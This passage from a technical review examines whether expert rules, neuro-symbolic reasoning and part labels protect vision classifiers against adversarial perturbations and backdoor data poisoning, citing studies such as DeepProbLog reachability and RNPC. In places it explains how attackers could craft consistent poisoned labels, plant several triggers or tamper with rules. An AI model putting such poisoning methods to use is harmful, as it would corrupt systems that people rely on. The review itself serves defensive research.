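| Size of perturbation | Ordinary classifier | Ordinary classifier in KEMLP | Adversarially trained classifier | Adversarially trained classifier in KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 98.3% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| 4/255 | 67.3% | 85.4% | 84.2% | 92.1% |
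| 8/255 | 43.1% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| 16/255 | 13.5% | 48.9% | 43.2% | 59.2% |
| 32/255 | 3.6% | 26.1% | 13.0% | 30.6% |

With perturbations of size 8/255, KEMLP, which adds detectors and rules to an ordinary classifier, worked as well as adversarial training and lost less accuracy on ordinary photographs. The comparison is unfair to adversarial training, however, because the perturbations in the table targeted only the main classifier, which is the whole adversarially trained system but only one part of KEMLP.

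Gürel and colleagues could not compute gradients through all of KEMLP because some detectors are not differentiable. To attack the whole system, they trained a single network to imitate KEMLP's answers on the training photographs, then tested KEMLP on adversarial examples made for that network. This is a weak substitute for an adaptive attack. KEMLP presumably answers correctly on nearly all of those photographs, so the imitation would resemble any other sign classifier and reflect little of how KEMLP resolves conflicts. No test involved an attacker who knew the rules and directly attacked the classifier and detectors together.

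The attack seems to have impaired the detectors even though it did not target them. As the perturbation grew from 16/255 to 32/255, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell by 9.9 percentage points and KEMLP's fell by 22.8. Even if KEMLP misclassified every additional photograph that the classifier did, this would explain less than half of its decline. The rest probably came mostly from detectors misreading the more heavily perturbed photographs.

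*Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2020) uses rules to reject inputs instead of correcting answers. A multi-label classifier assigns several labels to one picture, such as "cat" and "animal", and logical rules describe how the labels relate. Training penalises outputs that break the rules, and after training the system rejects pictures whose labels are inconsistent. The method detected adversarial examples best when the attacker did not know the rules. The paper also presents an adaptive attack that uses the rules. If an attacker can change "cat" to "car" and "animal" to "vehicle" at the same time, the labels stay consistent and the rules cannot detect the change.

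### Guarantees against a joint attack

A certificate avoids the question of how clever the attacker is. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, certify a system in two steps. They first use randomised smoothing to limit how far a perturbation can move each recogniser's output. If a smoothed recogniser gives a probability p, a perturbation of Euclidean length C cannot push it below

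Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ)

where σ is the noise level. They then look for the worst final answer that any combination of outputs within these limits could produce. The guarantee therefore covers an attacker who knows the rules and attacks every recogniser together, and it doesn't require their failures to be independent.

The rules form a Markov logic network, which gives each combination of true and false statements a weight that depends on the rules it satisfies. The probability of "stop sign" is the total weight of the combinations that include it, divided by the total weight of all combinations. Each new statement doubles the number of combinations, so 30 statements produce more than a billion. Yang and colleagues prove that checking robustness is in general at least as hard as estimating such probabilities. Their method assumes that a program can compute the two totals exactly. It then bounds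 the totals separately, which gives a valid limit that is sometimes looser than necessary.

The stop-sign example shows how a joint attack affects redundancy. Suppose that for one photograph the three smoothed recognisers give "stop sign" probabilities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.85, and strict rules require all three to agree, so their log-odds add up as before. A perturbation of length σ/2 cannot lower the probabilities below about 0.87, 0.70 and 0.70. At those values, their log-odds still total about 3.7, so the answer is safe, and it remains safe up to a perturbation length of about 1.24σ.

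The main classifier alone would have been safe against perturbations of up to 1.64σ. Adding two detectors weakens the guarantee for this photograph, because the certificate assumes the worst case for all three readings at once, and the less confident readings can flip under smaller perturbations. The system may be safe against larger perturbations than the certificate guarantees, since a single perturbation might not be able to move all three readings to their worst values. Detectors can still improve certified accuracy overall by helping with photographs that the main classifier gets wrong or is unsure about.

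Yang and colleagues report such an improvement on photographs of primates, using rules about which categories contain or exclude each other. Certified robustness was above 50% when an attacker could perturb the input to half of the recognisers by a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. They also report that the system's certified robustness exceeded that of a single network even when the attacker could attack every recogniser.

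The first scenario would make more sense with several cameras than with a single photograph, where it is hard to imagine because any change alters the input to every recogniser. The perturbation is also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photograph changes each value by only about 0.33/255.

On a second task, extracting relations from stock-market news, certified robustness was almost 100% when every recogniser was under attack. But the limit of 0.5 here applied to the change in the recognisers' confidence, so the result certifies the reasoning step and does not show how many words an attacker would have to change to shift the confidence that far.

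Exact reasoning becomes impractical as the number of rules grows, so *CARE* (2022) approximates it with a graph neural network, which passes information between connected statements. For pictures of words, for example, the rules specify which letter appears at each position in each known word, so a misread letter may conflict with the others. *CARE* reports significantly higher certified robustness than earlier certified defences on large image datasets and on detecting malicious PDF files. Its guarantee also holds against attackers who know the rules.

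### Correcting a wrong concept

In the systems described so far, concepts support an existing classifier. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) studies a kind of concept bottleneck model that has no main classifier. A neural network identifies attributes such as colour and shape, and a probabilistic circuit uses them to produce an answer, based on how likely each combination of attributes and classes is. People supply the attributes and their labels, but the circuit learns the relationships from data instead of using written rules.

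For each combination of attributes, the original model, called an NPC, multiplies the probability that the picture has that combination by the probability that a picture with that combination belongs to the class. It then adds up the products. Chen and Zhao prove that the total change in the class probabilities cannot exceed the sum of the changes in the attribute probabilities. This calculation therefore doesn't amplify the errors an attack causes in the attribute probabilities, but it doesn't necessarily correct them either.

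Take a no-entry sign that the training data describe as red, circular and marked with a slash. If an attacker makes the network read "blue", most of the probability moves to "blue, circle, slash". The circuit may never have seen this combination, so it provides little support for "no entry". Chen and Zhao's improved version, RNPC, counts such near misses towards the class they most resemble. It measures the distance between two combinations by the number of attributes in which they differ. If combinations from different classes always differ in at least d attributes, the model can tolerate

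r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

wrong attributes, where the brackets mean rounding down. Error-correcting codes use the same principle to repair messages sent over noisy lines.

Suppose d = 3, so r = 1. After the attack, the network gives "red" a probability of 0.1, and "circle" and "slash" 0.95 each. The probability that all three attributes match is 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.09. RNPC instead uses the probability that at least two match, which is about 0.91, so the attack has little effect. If the attacker also reduces "circle" to 0.1, this probability falls to about 0.18, and RNPC no longer protects against the attack.

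The experiments largely agree with this. When the task was to add five handwritten digits shown in images, an attack that changed one digit's pixel values by up to 0.11 each (about 28/255) reduced the original model's accuracy to below 40%, while RNPC stayed above 80%. RNPC's advantage was clearest when no more than r digits were attacked. With two of the five attacked, its accuracy was up to 37 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative.

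However, Chen and Zhao had made the task suitable for the method. Of the 100,000 possible five-digit combinations, their dataset contained only ten, which they chose so that any two differed in all five positions. Each digit also occupied its own part of the image, which probably made it easier to disturb one without disturbing the others. By contrast, the colour and shape of a road sign occupy many of the same pixels.

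Real road signs were much harder. In the full German dataset, some classes differ in only one attribute, so r = 0 and the model cannot safely correct anything. Chen and Zhao therefore merged 29 kinds of sign into four classes, including one for all eight speed limits from 20 to 120. This raised r to 1 but removed distinctions that a driver needs.

Even then, an attack on one attribute also made the network misread others. Diamond-shaped signs in this dataset were always white, for instance, so the network may have used the shape to recognise the colour. RNPC did no better than the original model here, and their advantage over other bottleneck models shrank as the perturbations grew. Adversarial training against one randomly chosen attribute at a time reduced the spread of errors to other attributes and made both models more robust.

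Chen and Zhao mention repeating an attribute in the list as a simple way to increase r. If shape is listed twice, for example, two signs that differ in shape differ in two entries. But if the same network supplies both copies, a single mistake changes both, so the larger r adds no protection. A new attribute helps only if the attacker has to do extra work to change it.

The attacker in these experiments knew the network's parameters and, in some tests, attacked all the digits together, but only tried to make the chosen readings wrong. An adaptive attacker would push them towards a combination that belongs to another class. With five digits and r = 2, changing three to match another class would bring the reading within two digits of that class's combination, and the correction would then favour the wrong answer. Chen and Zhao did not report such an attack, so the results probably overstate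 how well RNPC would withstand an attacker who knew its method.

### Searching for broken rules

Expert rules can also help test an existing classifier. In a position paper, Dankworth and Schwalbe propose searching for small perturbations that make a network violate a rule such as "anything red and octagonal is a stop sign". An ordinary sign classifier doesn't output "red" or "octagonal", so they would add a linear detector for each concept, as in a post-hoc bottleneck.

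To search with gradients, they replace true and false with numbers between 0 and 1. In one common version, the truth value of this rule is

1 − red × octagonal × (1 − stop sign)

With readings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the rule's value is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50. The attack changes the pixels to push this value towards 0, which requires the network to still detect a red octagon but no longer recognise a stop sign. The reverse rule, that anything not octagonal is not a stop sign, would expose a different fault, in which the network still answers "stop sign" although the detector no longer finds an octagon.

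Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that any output that counts as a success for the first rule also counts as one for an ordinary attack on "stop sign". The first rule also requires the concepts to stay in place. They hypothesise that this restriction will make the search more efficient and the resulting examples especially useful for adversarial training. The proof doesn't establish either benefit, and the paper reports no experiments. The search could also become less efficient, because a smaller set of successful outputs can be harder to find.

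A violated rule also doesn't show which part failed. The network may have misclassified a red octagon, or the added detector may have detected an octagon that was not there. And if a perturbation changes the detected shape from an octagon to a triangle and the network's answer to "yield", both rules about stop signs still hold, so a search for broken rules would miss the misread stop sign.

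## Do expert rules protect against poisoned training data?

An attacker who can tamper with the training data can use training to create a weakness in the model instead of searching for one afterwards. If some training images carry both a trigger, such as the yellow Post-it note, and a false label, a purely data-driven model can learn to link the trigger directly to the attacker's chosen answer. A neuro-symbolic model with fixed rules can't learn this direct link. The attacker can still corrupt the concept recogniser, but the attack works only if the unchanged rules derive the chosen answer from the false concepts.

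### How rules limit the attacker

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on DeepProbLog, which feeds a neural network's outputs into a logic program. In one task, the model must multiply a handwritten digit, given as a picture, by a second digit, given as a number and called the context. The network reads the picture, and a fixed rule does the multiplication. The attacker can change pictures and final labels in the training data, but not the context or the rule.

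DeepProbLog learns from the products alone, without labels for the individual digits. The probability of an answer y is the total probability of the readings z that produce it:

P(y | x, c) = Σ p(z | x), summed over every digit z with z × c = y

Suppose the attacker wants the answer 24, so they add a white square to a picture of a 7 and label the example "24". If the context is 4, only a 6 gives a product of 24, so training makes the network more likely to read the square as a 6. If the context is 5, no digit gives 24, so the probability of 24 stays at zero whatever the network learns, and the poisoned example doesn't help the attacker.

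The same limit applies after training. A network that reads the square as a 6 will produce 24 only when the context is 4. Corallo and colleagues define the reachability of a target t as the highest success rate that the rules allow if the trigger always produces the same reading:

R(t) = max over z of P(K(z, c) = t)

Here K(z, c) is the answer that the rules derive from reading z and context c, and the probability is over the contexts that occur in the test data. If all ten contexts are equally common, the target 0 has a reachability of 100%, because a picture read as 0 gives a product of 0 in every context. The target 24 has a reachability of 10%, because the picture can be read as 3, 4, 6 or 8, but each reading gives 24 in only one context. The target 13 has a reachability of 0%, because no two single digits multiply to 13.

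### Multiplication and addition

To isolate the effect of the rules, Corallo and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a neural network that used the same image encoder, training data and optimisation settings, but had a learned output layer instead of a logic program. They poisoned 10% of the training examples and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Both models remained about 98% accurate on clean digits.

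They used four kinds of trigger. BadNet adds a small patch, WaNet slightly warps the whole picture, ReFool blends in a reflection, and FTrojan makes a hard-to-see change to some of the picture's frequency components. The table shows the results for BadNet on multiplication.

| Target | Reachability | Attack success rate: DeepProbLog | Attack success rate: neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
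| 1 | 10% | 8.2% | 80.1% |
| 13 | 0% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 24 | 10% | 10.0% | 80.7% |
| 81 | 10% | 7.3% | 80.1% |

The rules gave no protection when the target was 0 and complete protection when it was 13. The neural network's lower rates reflect differences between runs rather than partial resistance to the attack. For target 13, the average of 59.9% has a standard deviation of 48.9 percentage points, which is what we would expect if the backdoor worked almost perfectly in three of the five runs and failed in the other two. WaNet and ReFool reached that target about 89% of the time on the neural network and never on DeepProbLog.

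FTrojan failed on both digit tasks for both models. Its reported success rates were 19.0% for target 0 and 3.8% for target 24, which nearly match the share of digit pairs with those products (19 and 4 of the 100 possible pairs). The reported rates therefore seem to include pictures whose correct answer was already the target, although the paper's definition excludes them. This barely affects the comparison between 10% and 81%, but it means some of DeepProbLog's low rates are close to what a failed attack would score.

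In the addition task, every target has a reachability of about 10%, because a fixed reading gives a particular sum in only one context. Attacks on DeepProbLog succeeded at most 10.1% of the time, while BadNet, WaNet and ReFool succeeded against the neural network at least 84% of the time.

The network inside DeepProbLog still learned to recognise the trigger. Even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned, triggered pictures formed a separate cluster in its internal representation. The rules only stopped the trigger from producing the attacker's answer. If engineers later reused the network with looser rules, the backdoor might start to work.

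The 10% limit also depends on the contexts. If nine out of ten inputs had the context 4, a trigger that the network reads as 6 would produce 24 nine times out of ten. An attacker who can see the context but not change it might also plant several triggers and use whichever fits. Four triggers, read as 3, 4, 6 and 8, would raise the limit for 24 from one context in ten to four. Ten triggers would be enough to reach a sum of 9 in every context. Corallo and colleagues tested only one trigger at a time, so their results don't show how well a network could learn several.

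### Clothes and driving

The rules were much less protective in a clothing task. The model receives a picture of one item and, as context, the name of a second. It must identify the first item, and the rules allow only answers compatible with the second. Two items are compatible if they belong on different parts of the body and suit the same season, though some items suit every season.

A bag is compatible with everything except another bag, so an attacker who wants the answer "bag" can succeed in nine of the ten contexts. Reachability is only about 81%, though, because bags are the second item in about 18% of the test examples. Results for the third task and a driving task, again for BadNet, appear below.

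| Task and target | Reachability | Attack success rate: DeepProbLog | Attack success rate: neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes: bag | 81.2% | 81.6% | 99.9% |
| Clothes: trousers | 81.0% | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| Clothes: T-shirt | 60.5% | 58.8% | 99.4% |
| Clothes: ankle boot | 56.6% | 56.7% | 99.9% |
| Driving: forward | 100% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Driving: stop | 100% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Driving: no action | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
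| Driving: forward and stop | 0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |

Reachability predicts the results for clothes almost exactly. A few rates slightly exceed the supposed maximum, probably because of how the researchers averaged the runs. WaNet and ReFool also reached the bag and trousers targets at least 80% of the time. Defenders could therefore calculate before training which answers their rules leave exposed. Attackers could do the same, though less accurately if they have to guess how common each context is. For example, assuming that all contexts are equally common gives a reachability of 40% for the T-shirt, well below the 58.8% that BadNet achieved.

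In the driving task, the network reads 21 yes-or-no concepts from a traffic scene, and rules turn them into actions such as moving forward or stopping. There is no separate context, so the attacker can influence every concept, and a target is either completely reachable or completely unreachable. The rules blocked only the contradictory command to go forward and stop at the same time.

This protection isn't very valuable, because a real attacker would rarely want a contradictory command. They would more likely want the car to go forward when it should stop, and BadNet achieved the target "forward" 97.3% of the time. Better rules could exclude some other targets. For example, the rules allow "no action", although it never occurs in the clean data. Requiring the car to always move or stop would exclude it. No such rule can exclude "forward", since the car sometimes has to drive forward. To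 block that target, the system would need trusted information from outside the picture, such as a signal from the traffic light itself.

### When any wrong answer will do

Many attackers don't need a particular answer. Corallo and colleagues also trained the models to change each answer to the next one in the list when the trigger was present, and counted any wrong answer as a success. BadNet succeeded 92.6% of the time against DeepProbLog and 98.4% against the neural network in the addition task, 78.3% and 99.7% with clothes, and 95.7% and 94.6% in driving. On the addition task, WaNet was more successful against DeepProbLog (86.4%) than against the neural network (55.6%).

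Multiplication seemed to be an exception. WaNet's success rate was 0.6% against DeepProbLog and 83.3% against the neural network, and ReFool's rates were 12.7% and 91.2%. Corallo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of possible answers, which makes it harder to learn a change that satisfies the rule. The arithmetic shows the difficulty. To raise a sum by one, the network can always read the picture as the next digit up, except when it shows a 9. To raise a product by one, it needs a false reading z′ such that

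z′ × c = z × c + 1, or c × (z′ − z) = 1

This is possible only if the context c is 1, so no reading of the picture could produce the correct product for nearly all the poisoned labels. An attacker who understood the rule could choose better labels, such as 16 for a triggered picture of a 3 with context 4, as if the picture showed a 4. The next digit up would then be a consistent reading in every context except 0, where the product is always 0.

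*Towards Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks* (Guranda, 2025) poisoned digit sums in this consistent way, counting each triggered digit as a 1 and using the resulting sum as the label. The attack targeted a logic tensor network, which represents the truth of a rule as a number between 0 and 1 and trains the neural network to maximise that number. The attack always succeeded when the trigger was a 6 × 6 pixel square in the centre of one of the two pictures, and the model remained 95% accurate on clean sums. With a 4 × 4 square in the corner, the attack succeeded only 12% of the time.

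Putting the trigger on both pictures reduced the measured success rate to zero, partly because Guranda counted an attack as successful only if the model read each triggered digit as a 1. With a 6 × 6 square in the centre of both pictures, the model still gave the attacker's sum of 2 in 45% of cases. These results come from a single random seed, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

### Rules that only penalise: the Delft benchmark

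Guranda's thesis was one of several bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology in 2025 that tested neuro-symbolic models against backdoors. Two of the others used semantic loss, a training penalty for breaking logical rules. DeepProbLog's logic program still constrains the model after training, but this penalty no longer applies then, so the rules protect the network only if they stop it from learning the backdoor.

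In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Networks Against Backdoor Threats*, Hamar (2025) trained networks to recognise 45 attributes in photographs of 20 kinds of animal. The attack used WaNet to make the networks predict the attributes of an imaginary animal with an implausible mixture of features. For instance, it had hooves and flippers, and could fly but not swim. Hamar compared a plain network with three that had different sets of rules.

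One set linked strongly correlated attributes. Another contained about 500 implications that held for at least 95% of the animals, such as "an animal with flippers swims". Neither set protected the network much. For the last set, Hamar removed implications based on rare attributes and checked doubtful ones by hand, which left about 300. Only this set clearly reduced the attack's success, and all four networks were still about 90% accurate on clean photographs. Hamar's success rate gives partial credit for each attribute, so it isn't comparable with the rates for DeepProbLog.

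The hand-checking mattered because of the 95% threshold. An implication "if A, then B" counts as true for every animal that lacks A. If only two of the 20 animals eat insects, and one is big and the other small, "insect-eaters are big" fails for one animal and scores 19/20 = 95%. "Insect-eaters are small" gets the same score. The automatic method would accept both rules, and the penalty would push the network in opposite directions.

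Hamar concludes that protection depends on the quality of the rules, the strength of the attack, and whether the dataset's labels have real logical connections. Rules can't protect a target attribute that has no logical connection to the others. Stronger warping made the backdoor more successful, and so did poisoning 20% of the training images instead of 5% or 10%, even with the best rules.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Becerra Merodio, 2025) reports figures on how much the attack's target matters. The network had to recognise 40 attributes in celebrity photographs, and a BadNet patch was meant to make it detect a moustache.

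| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 98.82% |
| 50 rules, some about moustaches | 68.13% |
| 48 rules, none about moustaches | 99.47% |
| Four rules, all about moustaches | 99.89% |

Neither the rules about other attributes nor the four moustache rules alone helped. The four moustache rules possibly failed because the software adds up the penalties, so a shorter list has less influence on training. When Becerra Merodio made the penalty ten times as heavy for the 50 rules, the attack's success rate fell to 9.40%. But balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on present and absent attributes, also fell, from about 77% to 63.15%, where guessing would give 50%. The network may have just predicted fewer moustaches, which would lower the attack's success rate even if the network still recognised the patch. This study also used a single seed.

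The attacker in this experiment added the moustache label to the poisoned examples but left "no beard" unchanged, although the rules treated the two as incompatible. Over 80% of the faces had the "no beard" label, so most poisoned examples broke a rule. An attacker who changed both labels could have avoided the penalty for breaking it.

Anyone who inspects the training data can spot changed labels. *How Robust Is Neural-Symbolic Model Logic Tensor Networks Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning* (Chiru, 2025) tested attacks that keep the correct labels and alter only the pictures. When the task was to find the remainder after dividing one handwritten digit by another, these attacks succeeded at most about 15% of the time, compared with about 75% for attacks that changed labels.

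### Tampering with concepts, context and rules

DeepProbLog's results assume that the attacker can poison only pictures and final labels. Many hybrid models also learn from concept labels, which an attacker could poison too. For example, the attacker could take a picture of a stop sign that has a Post-it note on it, label it as a speed limit sign, and change its concept labels to match. The false concept labels would then satisfy every rule. Corallo and colleagues leave this stronger attack to future work.

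*CAT* (2024) describes an attack on concept bottleneck models that uses a chosen pattern of concept values to trigger a target class, and *Guarding the Gate* (2024) proposes a defence, ConceptGuard. A fixed rule, unlike a head trained on data, can't learn the trigger pattern. Even without concept labels, though, poisoning can affect what the concepts mean. Langeveld (2025), in *The Effect of Adverserial Attacks on Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, found that BadNet attacks generally raised an upper bound on the risk of reasoning shortcuts in DeepProbLog.

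The assumption that the context is trustworthy is just as important. In the multiplication task, an attacker who can also set the context can make the model classify the picture as 6, set the context to 4, and get 24 every time. The attacker still could not reach the target 13. In a real system, the context might come from a database or another sensor, so the protection depends on how secure that source is.

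An attacker who can edit the rules may not need to poison any data. For example, deleting the rules that make "forward" and "stop" incompatible could make a target with zero reachability reachable. Corallo and colleagues mention earlier work by Parmar that identifies symbolic knowledge as a possible point of attack, but neither their experiments nor the Delft theses tested tampering with the rules. People can at least read a written rule, while a backdoor in a neural network is spread over many parameters. Access controls and a record of changes would help protect a short list of rules, though a reviewer could easily miss one bad rule among Hamar's 300.

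Rules extracted from data may be vulnerable even if nobody can edit them directly. Hamar calculated the implications from a table of animals and their attributes, which the attack did not alter. An engineer might instead calculate them from the labels of individual photographs, after an attacker has poisoned 10% of the photographs with the imaginary animal. That animal has flippers but does not swim, so "an animal with flippers swims" would hold for at most 90% of the photographs. This is below the 95% threshold, so the method would discard a rule meant to block the attack.

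## Does showing a model which parts matter make it robust?

People can mark regions of a picture instead of naming concepts for the whole picture. An annotator might mark everything around a traffic sign as irrelevant, or divide a photograph of a bird into head, body, wings and feet. Researchers have used these marks to penalise models for relying on the wrong region, and to train models that recognise an object from its parts.

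### Penalising sensitivity to irrelevant pixels

Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, treats the gradient as an explanation of a model's answer. Like the earlier penalty on the background of a traffic sign, the method discourages sensitivity to irrelevant pixels. An expert sets A_nd to 1 if pixel d of image n should not matter and to 0 otherwise. Leaving out a standard term that keeps the parameters small, the training objective is

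minimise over θ: Σₙ [ L(f(xₙ), yₙ) + λ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² ]

where ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k.

Suppose a model with two classes has two inputs, the brightness of a pen stroke x₁ and of an irrelevant grey patch x₂, and gives the first class the probability p = σ(2x₁ + 3x₂). The derivative of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to x₂ is 3(1 − 2p). If p = 0.9, this is −2.4, and the penalty is 2.4²λ = 5.76λ. Reducing the patch's weight from 3 to 1 would lower the penalty to 0.64λ at the same p.

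Ross tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the patch revealed the digit, so every 7 had a patch of shade 80. In the test images, the shade was random. An ordinary network was 99.6% accurate on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When Ross marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as a network trained on digits without patches.

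This may not take many marked images. In another task using artificial coloured images, Ross could switch a network from one rule to another by marking 50 images, 0.2% of the training set, as long as every training batch included some of them. If nobody knows what to mark, Ross trains a series of models, each penalised for sensitivity to the features that most affected the previous ones, and lets an expert choose among them.

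But robustness to random patches doesn't imply robustness to attack, because an attacker can also alter the digit itself, where A is 0 and the penalty has no effect. The earlier classifier that averaged 900 weak features was right 0.13% of the time under attack. If half of these features are in the background and the penalty removes them, the average of the other 450 is still right only Φ(−2.12) ≈ 1.7% of the time.

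### A penalty that needs no expert

Ross did test a version of the penalty against adversarial examples, but with A set to 1 for every pixel. This version contains no expert knowledge. It works, if it does, for a purely mathematical reason. A small perturbation δ changes the loss by about δ · ∇ₓL, so if no pixel may change by more than ε, the loss can rise by at most about

ε × Σ_d |∂L/∂x_d|

Shrinking the whole gradient therefore limits the damage from small perturbations, whatever the picture shows. The approximation gets worse as the perturbations grow.

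On small images of digits and letters, the penalised networks were about as robust as adversarially trained ones to attacks designed on an undefended network, and more robust when the perturbations were large. Adversarial training worked better when the attacker had access to the defended network. The adversarial training also used only single-step gradient attacks, which are weaker than the multi-step attacks now in common use. Adversarial examples made for a penalised network fooled all the other networks, so an attacker could train a penalised network and use it to attack the others.

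In a study of 11 people, Ross found that participants identified 16.4% of the digits altered to fool a penalised network as the attacker's target, compared with 2.0% for an undefended network. But a model can be easy to fool even if some attacks on it look meaningful, as the failure of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence showed.

*Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists gradient penalties, including Ross's, with other defences and notes that adaptive attacks can evade most of them, but it gives no robust accuracy for Ross's penalty. Ross's own tests did not include a strong multi-step attack with repeated restarts, so they don't establish how robust the networks were. Even if they had shown the networks to be robust, that would be evidence for smooth gradients, not for expert annotations.

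### Recognising an object from its parts

Part labels contain more information than a mark for "irrelevant", because they show what each region is. Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, built a two-stage model. A segmentation network first estimates which part, if any, each pixel belongs to. A tiny classifier then predicts the class from the resulting map alone. One version first shrinks the map to a 4 × 4 grid, which preserves roughly where each part is.

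The researchers trained both stages together, using adversarial training to minimise

(1 − c) · (error in the class of x*) + c · (error in the parts of x*)

where x* is the photograph after an attack on its class, and c sets how much the part labels count. The comparison model was a ResNet-50 of nearly the same size, with the same kind of adversarial training.

The experiments used three datasets with part labels. Part-ImageNet has 11 broad classes such as "reptile", Cityscapes has people and vehicles photographed from a car, and PASCAL-Part has five classes. The table shows results for the 4 × 4 version under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between ordinary and robust accuracy. Here it is set to favour ordinary accuracy.

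| Dataset and training | ResNet-50: ordinary accuracy | ResNet-50: robust accuracy | Part model: ordinary accuracy | Part model: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-ImageNet, standard | 74.7% | 37.7% | 85.6% | 39.4% |
| Cityscapes, standard | 79.5% | 68.4% | 94.8% | 70.2% |
| PASCAL-Part, standard | 47.1% | 37.8% | 49.6% | 38.5% |
| Part-ImageNet, TRADES | 90.6% | 7.7% | 90.9% | 19.8% |
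| Cityscapes, TRADES | 96.7% | 52.5% | 97.1% | 62.5% |
| PASCAL-Part, TRADES | 80.2% | 12.6% | 83.1% | 29.9% |

With standard adversarial training, the part model was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs from two of the datasets, but hardly more robust. With TRADES, its robust accuracy was 10 to 17 percentage points higher at similar ordinary accuracy. This advantage shrank when TRADES put more weight on robustness. At one setting, both models had 83.4% ordinary accuracy on Part-ImageNet, and robust accuracy was 38.0% for the part model and 31.2% for ResNet-50.

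These figures are more trustworthy than most in this field. Every step of the model is differentiable, so attacks can compute gradients from the class back to the pixels. Sitawarin and colleagues also tried attacks that first disrupt the part map and then the class, and none was stronger than AutoAttack. With perturbations of 32/255, accuracy fell below 2% on all three datasets, as expected if the attack works.

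### Scoring how the parts connect

ROCK, the model that Li and colleagues built, replaces the learned classifier with rules about which parts touch, such as a bird's head and torso. The segmentation network labels the parts, and ROCK keeps the largest connected patch of each. Two parts count as linked if their patches together form one connected region. The score of class c is a weighted sum over its rules r:

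S_c = Σᵣ Nᵣ · match(r, c) · Pᵣ ÷ Σᵣ Nᵣ

match(r, c) is 1 if the picture contains the link and 0 otherwise. Pᵣ is the network's confidence summed over the pixels of both parts, and Nᵣ is how often the link occurs in the training data.

Suppose "bird" has two rules. The head–torso link has N = 80 and P = 50, and the torso–leg link has N = 20 and P = 30. The score is (80 × 50 + 20 × 30)/100 = 46. If an attacker makes the network label a thin strip across the neck as background, the head–torso link disappears and the score falls to 6, although the network still labels most of the head and torso correctly.

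The yes-or-no match has no useful gradient, so Li and colleagues designed five adaptive attacks. Four disrupt the part labels across the whole picture, and the fifth ignores the match and lowers the rest of the score. None specifically targets the links, as an attack on the bird's neck would. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that shares two authors with ROCK, acknowledges that the non-differentiable step may have led to an overestimate of ROCK's robustness.

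On photographs of ten classes, ROCK was 23.3% accurate under a version of AutoAttack that could change each pixel by at most 1/255, while three purely data-driven networks scored between 2.7% and 3.9%. At 2/255, ROCK scored 5.7% and the others 0%. Under an attack that estimates gradients by querying the model, ROCK kept 52.3% accuracy at 8/255, compared with about 10% for the other networks. But an attacker allowed 8/255 can also make any change allowed at 2/255, so ROCK's robust accuracy at 8/255 can't be much above 5.7%, and the query attack must have missed most of the adversarial examples.

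### Separating the labels from the adversarial training

Sitawarin and colleagues tested enough variants on Part-ImageNet to show where the robustness in their standard setting comes from. The "two-headed" model in the table predicts the parts and the class from the same internal features, but doesn't use the part map to predict the class.

| Model | Adversarial training | Labels besides the class | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
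|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | None | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Part model | No | Parts | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | None | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Part model | Yes | None | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Part model | Yes | Outline of the whole object | 83.5% | 39.2% |
| Part model | Yes | Parts | 85.6% | 39.4% |
| Two-headed model | Yes | Parts | 85.7% | 39.4% |

Part labels provided no protection at 8/255 without adversarial training. Adding them to adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy by 8.7 percentage points but left robust accuracy about the same. Adversarial training therefore accounts for nearly 38 points of the part model's 39.4% robust accuracy, and the network's design accounts for about two. The labels might have added slightly more robust accuracy with a different value of c, since the researchers chose one that gave a robust accuracy similar to the baseline's.

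This comparison used only standard adversarial training. The larger gains in robustness came with TRADES, where nobody trained a part model without part labels. Some of those gains probably come from the labels, because the labels raise ordinary accuracy and TRADES lets engineers give up some of that accuracy for robustness.

The studies of concept bottlenecks lacked a control like the two-headed model, which did as well as the model that must derive its answer from the parts. The part labels therefore seem to help by improving the network's internal features, and the bottleneck itself adds little. Outlines of whole objects, which are easier to draw, raised ordinary accuracy about three quarters as much as the part labels did.

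ROCK's results also suggest that adversarial training contributes more to robustness than the parts do. With the strongest training recipe, a purely data-driven network with the same backbone reached a robust accuracy of 25.1% at 8/255 on the ten classes, up from 0% without adversarial training. ROCK reached 31.7%, which is 6.6 points higher. On a dataset of 125 classes, its advantage was 7.6 points. With standard adversarial training, the advantage was less than 1.5 points on both datasets. Since adversarial training doesn't remove the non-differentiable step, even these figures may overestimate ROCK's advantage.

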